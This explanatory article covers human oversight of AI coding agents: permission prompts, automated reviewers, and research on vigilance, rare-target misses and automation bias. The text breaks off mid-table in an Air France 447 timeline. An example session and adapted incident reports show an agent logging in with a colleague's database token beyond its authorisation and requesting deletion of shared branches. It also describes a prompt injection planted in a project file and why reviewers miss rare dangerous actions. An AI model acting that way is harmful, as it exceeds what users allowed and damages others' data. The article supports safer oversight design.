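# Human oversight of AI agent actions, and why people fail at supervising automated systems

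## What does a person do when overseeing an AI agent?

Human oversight of AI agents means that people approve, watch, check or reverse what an AI system does on their behalf. An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools to run code, edit files, send messages or call online services. An agent's mistake can delete a file or send it to a stranger, while a chatbot's usually just produces a wrong sentence. Developers commonly rely on a person to stop such actions, and the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of the AI systems it classes as high-risk.

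*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) defines human oversight as the mechanisms through which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override an automated system. The paper also points out that the overseer of an agent is usually its user, so the person who wants the job done also has to give permission, judge whether each step is correct and safe, and foresee what might follow from it.

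Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes an agent's work as a loop. The model plans a step, acts, observes the result, adjusts and repeats until it finishes the task or needs a person. Four parts determine what the agent does: the model, the harness (the instructions and guardrails around the model), the tools, and the environment (the product the agent runs in and the files and systems it can reach). People can set limits in any of these parts.

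### An example session

A developer who maintains a small booking website asks a coding agent to clean up the project and deploy it, which means putting the new version on the server that customers use. The agent first reads the project's files. Each read is a tool call, a single action that an agent requests. Other tool calls might run a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system) or send an email. The reads run immediately because the developer's settings contain an allow rule, which lets a whole class of actions run without asking. Then the agent requests to run the project's tests. No rule covers that, so the software shows a permission prompt, which pauses the agent until the developer allows or refuses that one action. The developer allows it.

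The agent works in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files, networks and programs it can reach. The developer has given it access to two outside systems, the web server and the team's shared code repository, because the job needs both. The agent gets an error when it tries to log in to the web server because its access token, a string of characters that works like a password, has expired. Anything that proves the right to use a system, such as a token, is called a credential. The agent searches the configuration files and finds a second token. A colleague created this one to administer the customer database, but it also gives access to the web server. The agent asks to run a command that logs in with this token. The command looks much like an ordinary deployment, the developer allows it, and the new site goes live.

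The agent then starts the clean-up by listing the branches in the shared repository (parallel versions of the code that people work on separately). It picks out fourteen whose names look old and requests permission to run a command that would delete them. Three of the fourteen hold a colleague's unfinished work. The request now waits on the developer's screen, below the trace, the record of the agent's steps. In some products, the developer could have left these decisions to an automated reviewer, a separate AI model that allows or blocks the agent's actions.

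Both events in this story are based on real incidents. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a 2026 engineering post about the company's coding agent, includes examples adapted from an internal incident log. In one, a user asked the agent to clean up old branches, and it issued a delete command on the shared server. In another, an agent met a login error and began searching settings and files for other tokens.

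### Where the person can act

The developer can start overseeing the agent before it runs by limiting what it may do. In Anthropic's apps, users can mark each kind of action as always allowed, needing approval or blocked. A block on deletions in the shared repository would have protected the colleague's work even while the developer was out of the room, regardless of why the agent attempted the deletion. But these limits apply to whole classes of action, so a rule on deletions covers abandoned and live branches alike. Broad allow rules can also undo the protection. A rule that permits any Python script permits everything a Python script can do, so Claude Code drops such rules when its automated reviewer takes over. Sandboxes have a related weakness, because a task that needs the network needs an opening in the sandbox. In the session, both dangerous requests went through the two openings.

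The developer could also have asked for a plan. Claude Code has a mode in which the agent lists the steps it intends to take, and the user reviews, edits and approves them all before anything happens. The user can then read one plan carefully instead of answering dozens of prompts. If the plan had mentioned deleting old branches, the developer could have explained that "old" meant copies on the developer's own machine. But a plan covers only what the agent expects, so no plan would have mentioned the expired token, which is where the agent began to improvise.

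Approval of a single action is the last check before the action takes effect. The person sees the exact command and can stop an irreversible step that every earlier safeguard let through. But the command does not show what the fourteen branches contain, which the developer has to know to judge it well. Approval prompts also present actions one at a time, so a harmful series of innocent-looking steps can pass. The prompts work only while people read them, and Anthropic reports that its users accept 93 per cent of them. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that operate ordinary software, therefore proposes matching the check to the stakes. Low-risk navigation may need only a log and a check afterwards, while high-impact actions generally call for a preview, a confirmation or explicit approval.

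With prompts switched off, the developer can still follow the trace and interrupt the agent. This helps when the agent goes wrong over a longer period, for example by searching one configuration file after another for a working token, but it does little against a deletion that finishes in under a second. Mitchell and colleagues add that agents generate intermediate steps faster than users can meaningfully review them.

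Sometimes the agent stops to ask the user a question, such as which branches count as old. Anthropic trains its models on ambiguous situations and reinforces pausing. Claude checks in roughly twice as often on complex tasks as on simple ones, while users interrupt it only slightly more often. Much of the extra human involvement in complex tasks therefore depends on the agent asking. This helps when the agent needs a preference only the user can supply, but not when it misjudges the situation and treats the matter as settled, as it did when it chose fourteen branches by name.

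Then the developer opens the finished site and tries it. This check can find a broken page before many customers do, but it misses the borrowed token because that leaves no mark on the site. Reviewing outputs alone does not reliably catch agents' errors, which Mitchell and colleagues give as a reason to supervise agents while they run.

An audit comes last, perhaps days later. The developer can use the trace to learn which token the agent used, then replace it, tighten the allow rules, and restore the lost branches if some machine still has a copy. But nobody can make a leaked customer list confidential again. A late check is more useful when the agent's actions can be undone, so Chen and colleagues count a preference for reversible actions among the mechanisms of oversight: drafts, recycle bins, and dry runs, which show what a command would do without carrying it out.

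Two common terms distinguish these arrangements by what happens when the person does nothing. A person is "in the loop" if the agent must wait for their response, as it does with plan approval, permission prompts and its own questions. A person is "on the loop" if the agent carries on unless they intervene, as when they watch a trace, so doing nothing has the same effect as consenting. Neither term covers limits set in advance or audits afterwards, because the person takes no part in the run itself.

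Many writers use "human in the loop" more loosely, so the phrase can describe a product whose user gives feedback but cannot stop anything. Mitchell and colleagues trace the phrase to aviation, where the person prevents unintended harm; autonomous weapons, where the person authorises consequential actions; and machine learning, where people's responses become training data.

### Supervisory control and the levels of automation

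Engineers studied this kind of work, known as supervisory control, long before language models. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed the remote control of underwater vehicles with mechanical arms, where a computer could do part of the job under a distant operator. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, a workshop report for the US National Research Council, use the term for everything a person does when dealing with a complex, partly automatic process through a computer. The term comes from an analogy with an office, where a manager gives general directions and the staff turn them into detailed actions and report back in summaries. The report's simplest example is a lift operator who sees a passenger coming and presses the button that reopens the doors.

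In their account, the supervisor has five functions: planning, instructing the computer, monitoring, intervening, and learning from the experience to plan better. The developer's options fit this cycle closely. Setting limits and approving plans are part of planning and instructing, reading the trace is part of monitoring, refusing or interrupting actions is part of intervening, and auditing is part of learning.

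Sheridan and Hennessy held that the human supervisor must be able to set subgoals, or intermediate aims. This part of the older account fits AI agents badly, because they set many of their own subgoals. The developer, for example, did not ask for a second token or a list of fourteen branches. The developer therefore has to judge both whether the agent is carrying out the request competently and whether they would have authorised its subgoals.

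Sheridan and Verplank also introduced a ten-level scale of automation, which *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) later revised. In its familiar form, the person does everything at level 1. At levels 2 to 4 the computer offers options, narrows them down, and then suggests one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it allows a limited time for a veto before it acts. At level 7 it acts and then informs the person, at level 8 it informs the person only on request, and at level 9 only if it decides to. At level 10 it acts without regard to the person. A permission prompt is level 5, and an allow rule combined with a visible trace is close to level 7. The line between in the loop and on the loop falls between levels 5 and 6, because level 6 is the first at which the computer acts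 if the person doesn't respond.

The 2000 model also split a task into four functions, each of which can have its own level of automation: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. In the session, the agent gathers the information, interprets it and decides on a deletion almost alone, and the developer only approves or rejects that deletion. A level 5 system can therefore look cautious even though the person relies on facts that the agent selected.

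A newer scale, from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng and colleagues, 2025), names its five levels after the user's role. An operator directs every action. A collaborator plans and works alongside the agent. A consultant supplies expertise and preferences while the agent leads. The agent involves an approver only when it fails, reaches a high-risk state or needs permission. An observer has activity logs and an emergency off switch. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting a company's own agents by risk, adopts these levels and calls for more rigorous controls as autonomy rises. Feng and colleagues leave open how to keep approvers from disengaging and giving meaningless approvals.

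All such scales record who has authority over an action, but two developers at the same level may differ in whether they read the prompt. The human factors researchers Jamieson and Skraaning go further, doubting that levels of automation are useful for design at all because the levels' predictive power is questionable.

### Why an agent's action can be dangerous

Anthropic gives four reasons why an agent might attempt something dangerous. The first is overeagerness, in which the agent understands the goal and tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised. Logging in with a colleague's token, for example, is hard to catch because it does solve the login problem. The second is an honest mistake about how far an action reaches, as when an agent thinks shared branches are abandoned. The third is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in content that the agent reads. If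 the booking site's project included a file from the internet with a line telling AI agents to send the configuration elsewhere, an agent might obey it. The fourth is a misaligned model, which pursues its own goal. Anthropic wrote that it did not currently see this in practice, though it evaluates every model it releases for misalignment. That is a company's judgement of its own products at one moment in 2026, and its incident log mainly concerns overeagerness and honest mistakes.

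Blocking the action works whether the agent is overeager, mistaken, affected by a prompt injection or pursuing its own goal. How far the developer can rely on the agent's explanation depends on which of these is the cause. An overeager agent may describe its step accurately and make it sound sensible. A mistaken agent repeats its mistake, for example by wrongly telling the developer that the branches are abandoned. In the other two cases, the explanation may be meant to win approval. Waiting for the agent to ask questions is also weakest in those two cases, because an honest question could keep the action from achieving its purpose.

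### Counting a reviewer's errors

Two rates describe the errors a human or automated reviewer can make when allowing or blocking actions. The miss rate is the share of dangerous actions that the reviewer allows. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless actions that the reviewer blocks. The practical effect of these rates depends on the base rate, which is the share of all actions that are dangerous.

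Anthropic found that its automated reviewer missed 17 per cent of real overeager actions and wrongly flagged 0.4 per cent of ordinary internal traffic. The table shows what those rates would mean for 100,000 actions if one in a thousand were dangerous, a figure chosen only for illustration.

| | Dangerous actions | Harmless actions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 83 | 400 | 483 |
| Allowed | 17 | 99,500 | 99,517 |
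| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 83 of the 483 blocked actions, about one in six, are dangerous, even though the reviewer blocks a very small share of harmless actions. If one action in a hundred were dangerous, about two thirds of the same reviewer's blocks would be correct. The 17 per cent miss rate is a rough figure because it comes from only 52 actions.

The same arithmetic applies to people. Someone who approves every request raises no false alarms and misses every harmful action, but at the base rate in the table they would still be right 999 times in 1,000. A high approval rate alone therefore cannot show whether the person is careless or the agent is mostly harmless. A developer who answered all 100,000 requests by hand would see, on average, 999 harmless requests for each harmful one.

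## Why do people miss failures in automation that usually works?

A developer who sees 999 harmless requests for each harmful one has the kind of job that psychologists have studied since the 1940s. Radar operators, airport screeners and radiologists also look for something that rarely appears, and they miss it more often than their eyesight or training would suggest. Attention falls during a long watch, and people search less thoroughly for things they rarely find. People who have an automatic aid also check the facts for themselves less than people without one. An agent's user can lose attention while following a scrolling trace, examine permission prompts less thoroughly because harmful ones are rare, and check less for themselves when relying on an automated reviewer.

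### The vigilance decrement

In the Second World War, British radar operators on anti-submarine patrols tended to miss echoes late in their watch. The psychologist Norman Mackworth built a laboratory version of their task and published the results in 1948. A pointer moved round a blank clock face, one step each second. Twelve times in every half hour, at irregular intervals, it jumped two steps, and the observer had to press a key on seeing this. The watch lasted two hours. Observers missed about 15 per cent of the double jumps in the first half hour and about a quarter of them after that, and they took longer to respond. Psychologists call this fall in detection the vigilance decrement.

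The decline was steepest between the first half hour and the second, but in some jobs it comes sooner. Lifeguards can start to miss more after five minutes of continuous watching, and experience reduces the decline but doesn't eliminate it.

Researchers disagree about the cause. One explanation is that the task is so monotonous that people stop putting effort into it and respond mechanically. Robertson and colleagues proposed a version of this in 1997, which they called mindlessness. Another is that watching for a rare signal is hard work and gradually uses up a limited supply of attention. *The Vigilance Decrement Reflects Limitations in Effortful Attention, Not Mindlessness* (Grier, Warm and colleagues, 2003) tested both explanations by asking people how demanding and stressful they found the work. Some participants did a traditional task, in which they responded only to the rare signal.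 Others did Robertson's version, which was meant to encourage mindlessness by having them respond to everything except the rare signal. Participants in both tasks reported high workload and stress, although they should have found the work easy if they were responding mindlessly.

That result counts against the simplest form of the boredom account, but it doesn't prove that attention runs out. Staying alert through boredom is also tiring, and it is hard to distinguish that tiredness from the effect of depleted attention with a questionnaire. Some later theorists therefore combine the two accounts, suggesting that people have as much attention as before but less control over it, so more of it goes to their own thoughts. An overseer needs rest and fewer demands if attention runs out, but a more varied job might help, even without a break, if attention wanders.

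Mackworth's result applies only partly to AI agents. His signal vanished within a second, but an agent's trace stays on the screen and the user can scroll back. Few users watch an agent for two hours without doing anything else. The closest match is someone whose job is to monitor many agents and interrupt the one that goes wrong.

### Rare targets

People miss rare things even when they can look for as long as they like, so time pressure and fatigue cannot explain every miss. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed this in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005). Volunteers looked for tools in pictures of jumbled, overlapping objects that resembled x-rays of luggage, and the researchers changed only how often a tool appeared. The volunteers missed about 7 per cent of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16 per cent when one in ten did, and 30 per cent when one in a hundred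 did.

This is called the prevalence effect, where "prevalence" means the base rate. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* distinguishes it from the older vigilance findings because the signal in a vigilance experiment is brief, while a radiologist's image remains until the radiologist moves on. As an example of the rates professionals face, the paper reports that three or four in every thousand women screened for breast cancer in North America have the disease.

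People seem to miss even more when targets are rarer still. Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a game in which players searched luggage for 78 kinds of illegal item. When a kind of item appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, players found it in 92 per cent of cases. For the 30 kinds that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time, they succeeded in only 27 per cent of cases. These rarer items appeared at close to the one-in-a-thousand rate used earlier for dangerous agent actions. Players have less at stake than screeners, but trained radiologists and airport security officers show the prevalence effect too.

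Rarity does not increase misses in every experiment. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* reports no rise in misses for rare abnormalities, even among novices, possibly because the task was fairly easy and errors were few. In simple experiments, some misses also occur because people get into the habit of pressing the "absent" key too quickly after a long run of empty displays. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* accepts this explanation for some circumstances. In one such experiment, searchers who could correct their last answer caught their own mistakes, but an agent's user often cannot take back approval of a command.

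#### How the threshold moves

When targets become rare, searchers seem to want more evidence before they say that a target is present, and to give up sooner when they haven't found one. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, describes these changes as a more conservative decision criterion and a lower quitting threshold. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports signs of both. Hits and false alarms both fall, "absent" answers come faster, and searchers look directly at fewer objects.

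Signal detection theory, the standard mathematics of such decisions, shows why a stricter criterion is not simply carelessness. Suppose that each request gives a reviewer some feeling of suspicion, which can be measured as a number. Harmless requests average 0 and dangerous ones average 2, and both vary around their average with a standard deviation of 1. The reviewer blocks every request that scores above a threshold *t*. The threshold that minimises the total cost of errors is

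*t* = *d*/2 + ln(*R*)/*d*

where *d* is the distance between the two averages, here 2. *R* is the number of harmless requests for each dangerous one, multiplied by the cost of a false alarm and divided by the cost of a miss.

If half of the requests are dangerous and both errors are equally bad, *R* is 1 and the best threshold is 1, halfway between the averages. The reviewer then misses 16 per cent of dangerous requests and blocks 16 per cent of harmless ones. If one request in a thousand is dangerous, *R* is 999 and the best threshold rises to about 4.5. A reviewer who uses this threshold makes the fewest errors possible, but blocks almost nothing and misses more than 99 per cent of the dangerous requests, despite being just as perceptive as before.

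Wolfe's searchers moved in the same direction, though much less far. The harm a miss can do should stop the threshold from rising. To bring it back to 1 in this example, the reviewer would have to consider one miss as bad as 999 false alarms, which may well be right if the miss lets an agent delete a customer database. But each false alarm immediately delays the reviewer's own work, and the reviewer almost never feels the harm from a miss. A general instruction to be careful does little to change how reviewers weigh the two.

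Quitting early is a different problem, because the reviewer never collects the evidence. A developer who reads only the first few words of a command cannot notice a problem in the rest, whatever their threshold for suspicion. Direct measurement is needed to find out how often agent users reach this state, known as approval fatigue.

### Complacency and automation bias

Supervisors of automation usually have help searching, unlike the person described so far, and that help changes how they search. Researchers call it complacency when people check an automated system less than its actual reliability warrants. They call it automation bias when people follow the system's advice, or treat the lack of an alert as a sign that nothing is wrong, instead of using other available evidence.

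*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency affects performance. Across two experiments, 40 people used a simple flight simulator for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. The system's reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either a low or a high level, and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others.

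After about 20 minutes, people whose automation had constant reliability caught roughly a third of its failures, while those whose automation varied in reliability caught about four fifths. Participants seem to have kept watching the automation when its record was uneven, and to have learned from a steady record that they could look elsewhere. When they had only the monitoring task, with no steering or fuel to manage, they detected failures very efficiently, and the automation's reliability made no difference. So they were able to see the failures, but missed them when something else needed their attention. People who use an agent to free up time for other work are usually in the same situation.

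*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who had an automatic aid with people who had none. According to *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, 80 students each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to follow a moving target, pressed buttons when their aircraft passed points on a map, and pressed others when a gauge entered a red zone. Half of the students had an aid that announced these events and recommended what to do. Of the 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions for six others. Participants knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always correct.

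Missing an event because the aid did not flag it is an error of omission. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18. Following the aid when other evidence contradicts it is an error of commission. Students with the aid made an average of 3.92 of these errors out of a possible six, and only about 5 per cent made none. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for monitoring made more errors of both kinds.

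Students who had the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events on average, compared with 83.7 for students without it. They did better on the many events that the aid handled correctly and much worse on the few that it got wrong. That trade-off makes sense if the goal is to reduce total errors, but less sense if the person's job is to catch the aid's mistakes.

This is why the miss rates of a machine and a person cannot simply be multiplied. Anthropic's automated reviewer misses 17 per cent of dangerous actions. If a person checking after it independently missed 3 per cent, as the unaided students did, only about 0.5 per cent would pass both. If the person instead trusted the reviewer whenever it raised no alarm, and missed 41 per cent, as the aided students did, about 7 per cent would pass. These figures come from very different tasks, so they can't be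 used to predict how a particular product would perform. But they show that much of the benefit expected from a second check can be lost when the second checker relies on the first.

#### Experts and physicians

In their review *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency and automation bias in experts as well as novices. They concluded that simple practice does not overcome complacency, that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias, and that teams are susceptible as well as individuals. They explained both largely through attention. People with several tasks look less often at the one a machine is handling, and sometimes they look at evidence against the machine's advice without taking it in.

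Experience doesn't consistently protect people from these failures. Mosier and colleagues found that more experienced pilots were more likely to make errors of omission. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) found that wrong AI suggestions made radiologists at every level of experience less accurate at reading mammograms, and that the least experienced were more likely to follow them.

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) report a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all received 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each physician worked through six written cases and could choose whether to consult diagnostic advice from ChatGPT. For one group, the advice was always correct. For the other, it contained deliberate errors in three cases. The group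 with the flawed advice scored 73 per cent on average for diagnostic reasoning, against 85 per cent for the other group, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment.

The trial had no group that worked without AI, so the gap combines the harm of wrong advice with the loss of correct advice that might have improved the score. It also used written cases, with errors in half of them, rather than real patients and rare errors. Errors that frequent should, if anything, have made the physicians more suspicious, but the trial showed that 20 hours of training did not enable them to filter out bad advice.

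Mitchell and colleagues connect this research to agents through a related bias called anchoring, in which people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. A permission prompt always shows the user a command the agent has already chosen, often with an explanation, before the user has thought about what to do.

### When is it sensible not to check?

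Moray and Inagaki argued in 2000 that researchers had been too quick to call operators complacent. To call behaviour complacent, they wrote in a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*, "is to blame the operator for failure to detect signals". A person with several instruments cannot look at all of them at once, and should look at a reliable instrument less often than an unreliable one, so even someone who divides attention perfectly will miss some failures. A missed failure is therefore not enough to show complacency. Researchers have to work out how often an ideal observer would have looked at the instrument, then show that the operator looked less often.

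The same calculation applies to the developer of the booking website. Suppose a careful check of one request takes two minutes and catches 80 per cent of dangerous requests. The expected time saved is the chance that the request is dangerous, times 0.8, times the time needed to repair the harm. The table uses invented figures for three requests.

| Request | Chance that it is dangerous | Time to repair the harm | Expected saving from a check |
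|---|---|---|---|
| Run the tests | 1 in 10,000 | 1 hour | 0.005 minutes |
| Deploy the site | 1 in 1,000 | 20 hours | About 1 minute |
| Delete shared branches | 1 in 100 | 20 hours | About 10 minutes |

Only the third request is worth two minutes of checking. A developer who approves the first two unread and studies the third is checking as well as anyone could, even though a bad deployment will eventually get through. One who approves all three unread is complacent in the strict sense, but an observer who saw only the failed deployment could not tell which kind of developer had approved it.

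The calculation depends on numbers that the developer doesn't have. A record of 500 approvals without any harm barely distinguishes an agent that goes wrong once in 1,000 actions, which has a 61 per cent chance of producing that record, from one that goes wrong once in 10,000, which has a 95 per cent chance. The right amount of checking differs tenfold between the two, yet it is natural to conclude from such a record that the agent is safe. Past reliability is also a poor guide when the agent meets something new, such as a web page containing a prompt injection. And the person who saves two minutes by skipping the check may not be the person harmed by a mistake. If the branches belong to a colleague, skipping the check can suit the developer and still be a bad decision for the team.

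The experiments partly support the objection. In the simulator study by Parasuraman and colleagues, participants missed failures only when they had other work to do, which is more consistent with dividing attention sensibly than with laziness. The students in Skitka's study scored higher overall by relying on the aid.

Other details fit less well with the idea that the students were saving attention for a better use. Their steering was not significantly better than that of the students without an aid, and they didn't report an easier task or less effort. They also underestimated the aid, thinking that it announced about 81 per cent of events when the true figure was 94 per cent, and still followed it against gauges that they knew to be accurate. If they believed that the aid was wrong nearly one time in five, they had good reason to check the gauges, which were on the same screen.

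*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* attempts to supply the missing standard by calculating the best pattern of looking for a flight simulation with one automated task. In the model, this pattern is the same however reliable the automation is. When the model was applied to earlier data, people with constant, highly reliable automation had, by the model's measure, monitored less efficiently than they could have. That does not necessarily mean they monitored too little, so the result does not settle whether they were complacent.

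*Misuse of automated decision aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008) measured complacency more directly. Its 24 participants ran a simulated process plant with an aid that diagnosed faults. The researchers knew which readings a person would have to check to verify each diagnosis, and they counted how many of these the participants checked. Participants checked less than full verification required, and those who followed a wrong diagnosis tended to have checked the least. With this method, researchers don't have to infer complacency from a missed failure. However, it treats complete verification as the ideal and ignores the time and effort that checking takes, which was part of Moray and Inagaki's point.

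The objection therefore changes what to measure in people who supervise agents. A count of the harmful actions they approved is hard to interpret without knowing the stakes and how much time and effort checking would have taken. Spending the same two seconds on a test run and on a deletion is a better sign of poor supervision. But even a perfectly rational user will let some harmful actions through, so the objection doesn't make that user a reliable last safeguard.

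### Remedies that researchers have tested

Mackworth found that shorter working periods, breaks, and feedback on performance all slowed the vigilance decrement. Amphetamines also helped in the short term. Aviation security screeners in the European Union normally look at x-ray images for no more than 20 minutes at a time, then do something else for at least ten. Mitchell and colleagues recommend similar rotation for people who oversee AI agents, along with training in recognising fatigue. Rotation requires someone to hand over to, which a developer working alone doesn't have. Breaks also don't solve the problem that dangerous requests are rare.

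The effect of rarity has been harder to reduce. Researchers have made searchers wait before answering, filmed them, shown them half of the display at a time, and used eye trackers to point out areas they had not yet examined. None of these removed the effect. Asking people to pick the item that most resembled the target did remove it, but they then also picked something from every display without a target. When experimenters added a second step asking people to decide whether the chosen item was a target, the effect came back.

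#### Planted test items

The most promising method is to make targets less rare by adding fake ones. Many countries require this in airport screening, where a system called Threat Image Projection inserts pictures of guns or explosives into x-rays of real bags. Screeners who raise an alarm learn immediately whether the image was planted. Employers use the results mainly to train screeners and monitor their performance, and a screener whose monthly score falls too low has to retrain.

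Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested whether planted targets also help people find the real ones. In the first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among shapes like an L. One in ten of the 250 real displays contained a T. In one condition, the experimenters mixed in 50 extra displays that all contained a T and told the students afterwards where it was. Students found more of the real targets in this condition, and false alarms stayed rare. A single block of extra displays in the middle of the task, half of them with targets, worked about equally well. In a later experiment with 32 students and a harder display, planted targets raised detection from 68 to 76 per cent.

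In a second experiment, where the students looked for two targets, a T and an O, the benefit was specific to the kind of target planted. When every planted target was a T, the students got better at finding real Ts but no better at finding real Os. The gain for each letter grew with its share of the planted displays. Eye tracking suggested that this happened because students looked first at shapes that resembled the frequently planted letter. They did not examine more items overall. Planted targets seem to work by making people expect that kind of target more often. Feedback did not explain the benefit.

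For agents, planted deletions might therefore make a reviewer better at noticing deletions without helping them notice a borrowed token. The method is also likely to be least useful against errors nobody has thought of, since nobody will have planted examples of them.

Another difficulty is that dangerous agent requests may be much rarer than the real targets in these experiments, which appeared in at least one display in ten. If one agent request in a thousand is dangerous, raising the apparent rate to one in ten takes about 110 planted requests for every 1,000 real ones. Each planted request interrupts the user and must be impossible to carry out even if the user approves it. Planting fewer would interrupt the user less, but there is no evidence here that a small number would have the same effect.

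Other results are less encouraging. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* recounts seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to reduce the effect of rarity. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, but they also increased false alarms, an increase not seen in Becker's students. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each image. Planted items may still be worth using for measurement, because they let an organisation count how many known dangerous requests its reviewers stop, which it cannot do from ordinary approvals.

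#### Warnings, partners and practice with failures

Skitka tested simpler measures in a second experiment with 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. Some learned only that they could verify the aid's instructions, while others learned that they had to. Another group also learned about errors of omission and commission and how to avoid them. Half of the participants saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction from the aid.

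Neither the partner, the word "Verify" nor the order to verify made a significant difference. Explaining the errors to students did reduce errors of commission, to an average of 2.59 out of six, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. But these students missed just as many unannounced events as everyone else. The result is more hopeful than Parasuraman and Manzey's general conclusion about training, although even these students obeyed more than two in five of the wrong instructions.

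The EU AI Act expects people who oversee high-risk systems to remain aware of automation bias. On this evidence, awareness can make people somewhat more willing to question a system's messages. It helps less when the system gives no message, because nothing reminds them to check.

People may check an automated aid more carefully if they have seen it fail than if they have only been told that it can. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey exposed some participants to wrong diagnoses during training and only told others that the aid could be wrong. Those who had seen it fail later checked significantly more of the readings needed to verify its advice. The study was small and tested people soon after training. A developer who sees an agent make a serious mistake in a practice project may check more carefully the next day, but over the following months of harmless requests, they will learn to expect no mistakes.

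## Why is it hard to take over after relying on automation?

A supervisor has to notice when an agent goes wrong and then fix the problem. Suppose the booking site stops working halfway through a deployment. The developer can easily see that it is down, but then has to find out what the agent changed, work out which change caused the fault and repair it by hand, perhaps for the first time in months. Research on pilots and plant operators suggests that people often recover badly from failures in work that a machine normally does for them. They don't know what state the system is in, and they are out of practice.

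### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) explained how automating a job can make the remaining human work harder. She wrote mainly about process industries, where operators had once adjusted the controls by hand. She argued that designers who regard the operator as unreliable automate as much as they can. The operator is left with the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate, which may be an arbitrary collection, and also has to watch the automation and take over when it fails.

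Taking over requires skills that fade without use. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new setting with a few adjustments, while a novice overshoots and has to keep correcting. After a long period of only watching, the experienced operator may handle the controls like a novice and then have trouble telling whether a strange reading comes from the original fault or from a clumsy correction. People also tend to take over when something is already wrong, which requires more skill than usual.

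Knowledge also fades, because people recall best what they use often. They come to understand a process by operating it and seeing the results, so classroom teaching is a poor substitute. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her time depended on operators who had learned the job by hand, and that their successors would never have that experience. Operators also need to know the current state of the process. Manual operators sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before taking control to learn it, but someone who has to take over immediately must act without that knowledge.

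Monitoring an automated system is no easier than taking over from it. A company installs a computer because it makes certain decisions better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is working properly. The computer works faster and weighs more factors, so the operator cannot verify each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the results seem acceptable. Bainbridge called this an impossible task, which overstates the difficulty of supervising AI agents, because part of the user's job is to say what they want. For example, a developer knows better than any agent whether they meant to delete a colleague's branches.

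Bainbridge's last irony concerns training. Frequent alarms give operators plenty of practice, so the most reliable systems may need the largest investment in training.

### Losing track of the system

Later researchers studied the operator's current picture of the system under the name situation awareness. Mica Endsley, who developed the standard account, divides it into three levels: perceiving the relevant facts, understanding them and projecting what will follow. In the booking site session, the developer reaches the first level by noticing that the agent has logged in with a different token. The second is realising that this token also gives access to the customer database. The third is foreseeing that the agent's next mistake could damage customers' records. The developer can learn about the token from a trace, but needs to know the system to reach the other two levels.

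In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that imitates a specialist's decisions, and then made the system fail. Low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure, and how much awareness people lost depended strongly on how much control they had kept. Endsley and Kiris concluded that people most likely lost awareness because they shifted from active to passive processing, receiving decisions instead of working them out.

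A later experiment complicates that explanation, because it suggests that a person may know what is going on and still struggle to take over. Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, had 30 people perform a simulated control task in which the automation failed several times. Automation helped most in normal operation when it carried out the actions, but people who no longer carried out the actions themselves recovered less well from failures. Situation awareness was higher when the automation chose between options.

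### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The final report by the BEA (2012), the French air accident investigation agency, reconstructs the last minutes from the flight recorders. First, ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected because the speed readings were no longer consistent, and the flight computers switched to a mode without the usual protection against a stall. In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift, and pilots recover by lowering the nose.

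| Time (UTC) | What the aircraft did | What the crew did and knew |
|---|---|---|
| About 2:02 | Cruised on autopilot at 35,000 feet | The captain left to rest, leaving two co-pilots in the cockpit |
| 2:10:05 | The autopilot disconnected, followed by the automatic thrust control | One co-pilot took the controls and raised the nose |
| 2:10:16 | Climbed | The other co-pilot said that they had lost the speed readings |
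| 2:10:51 | Sounded a stall warning, which then continued for 54 seconds | The co-pilot at the controls kept the nose up |
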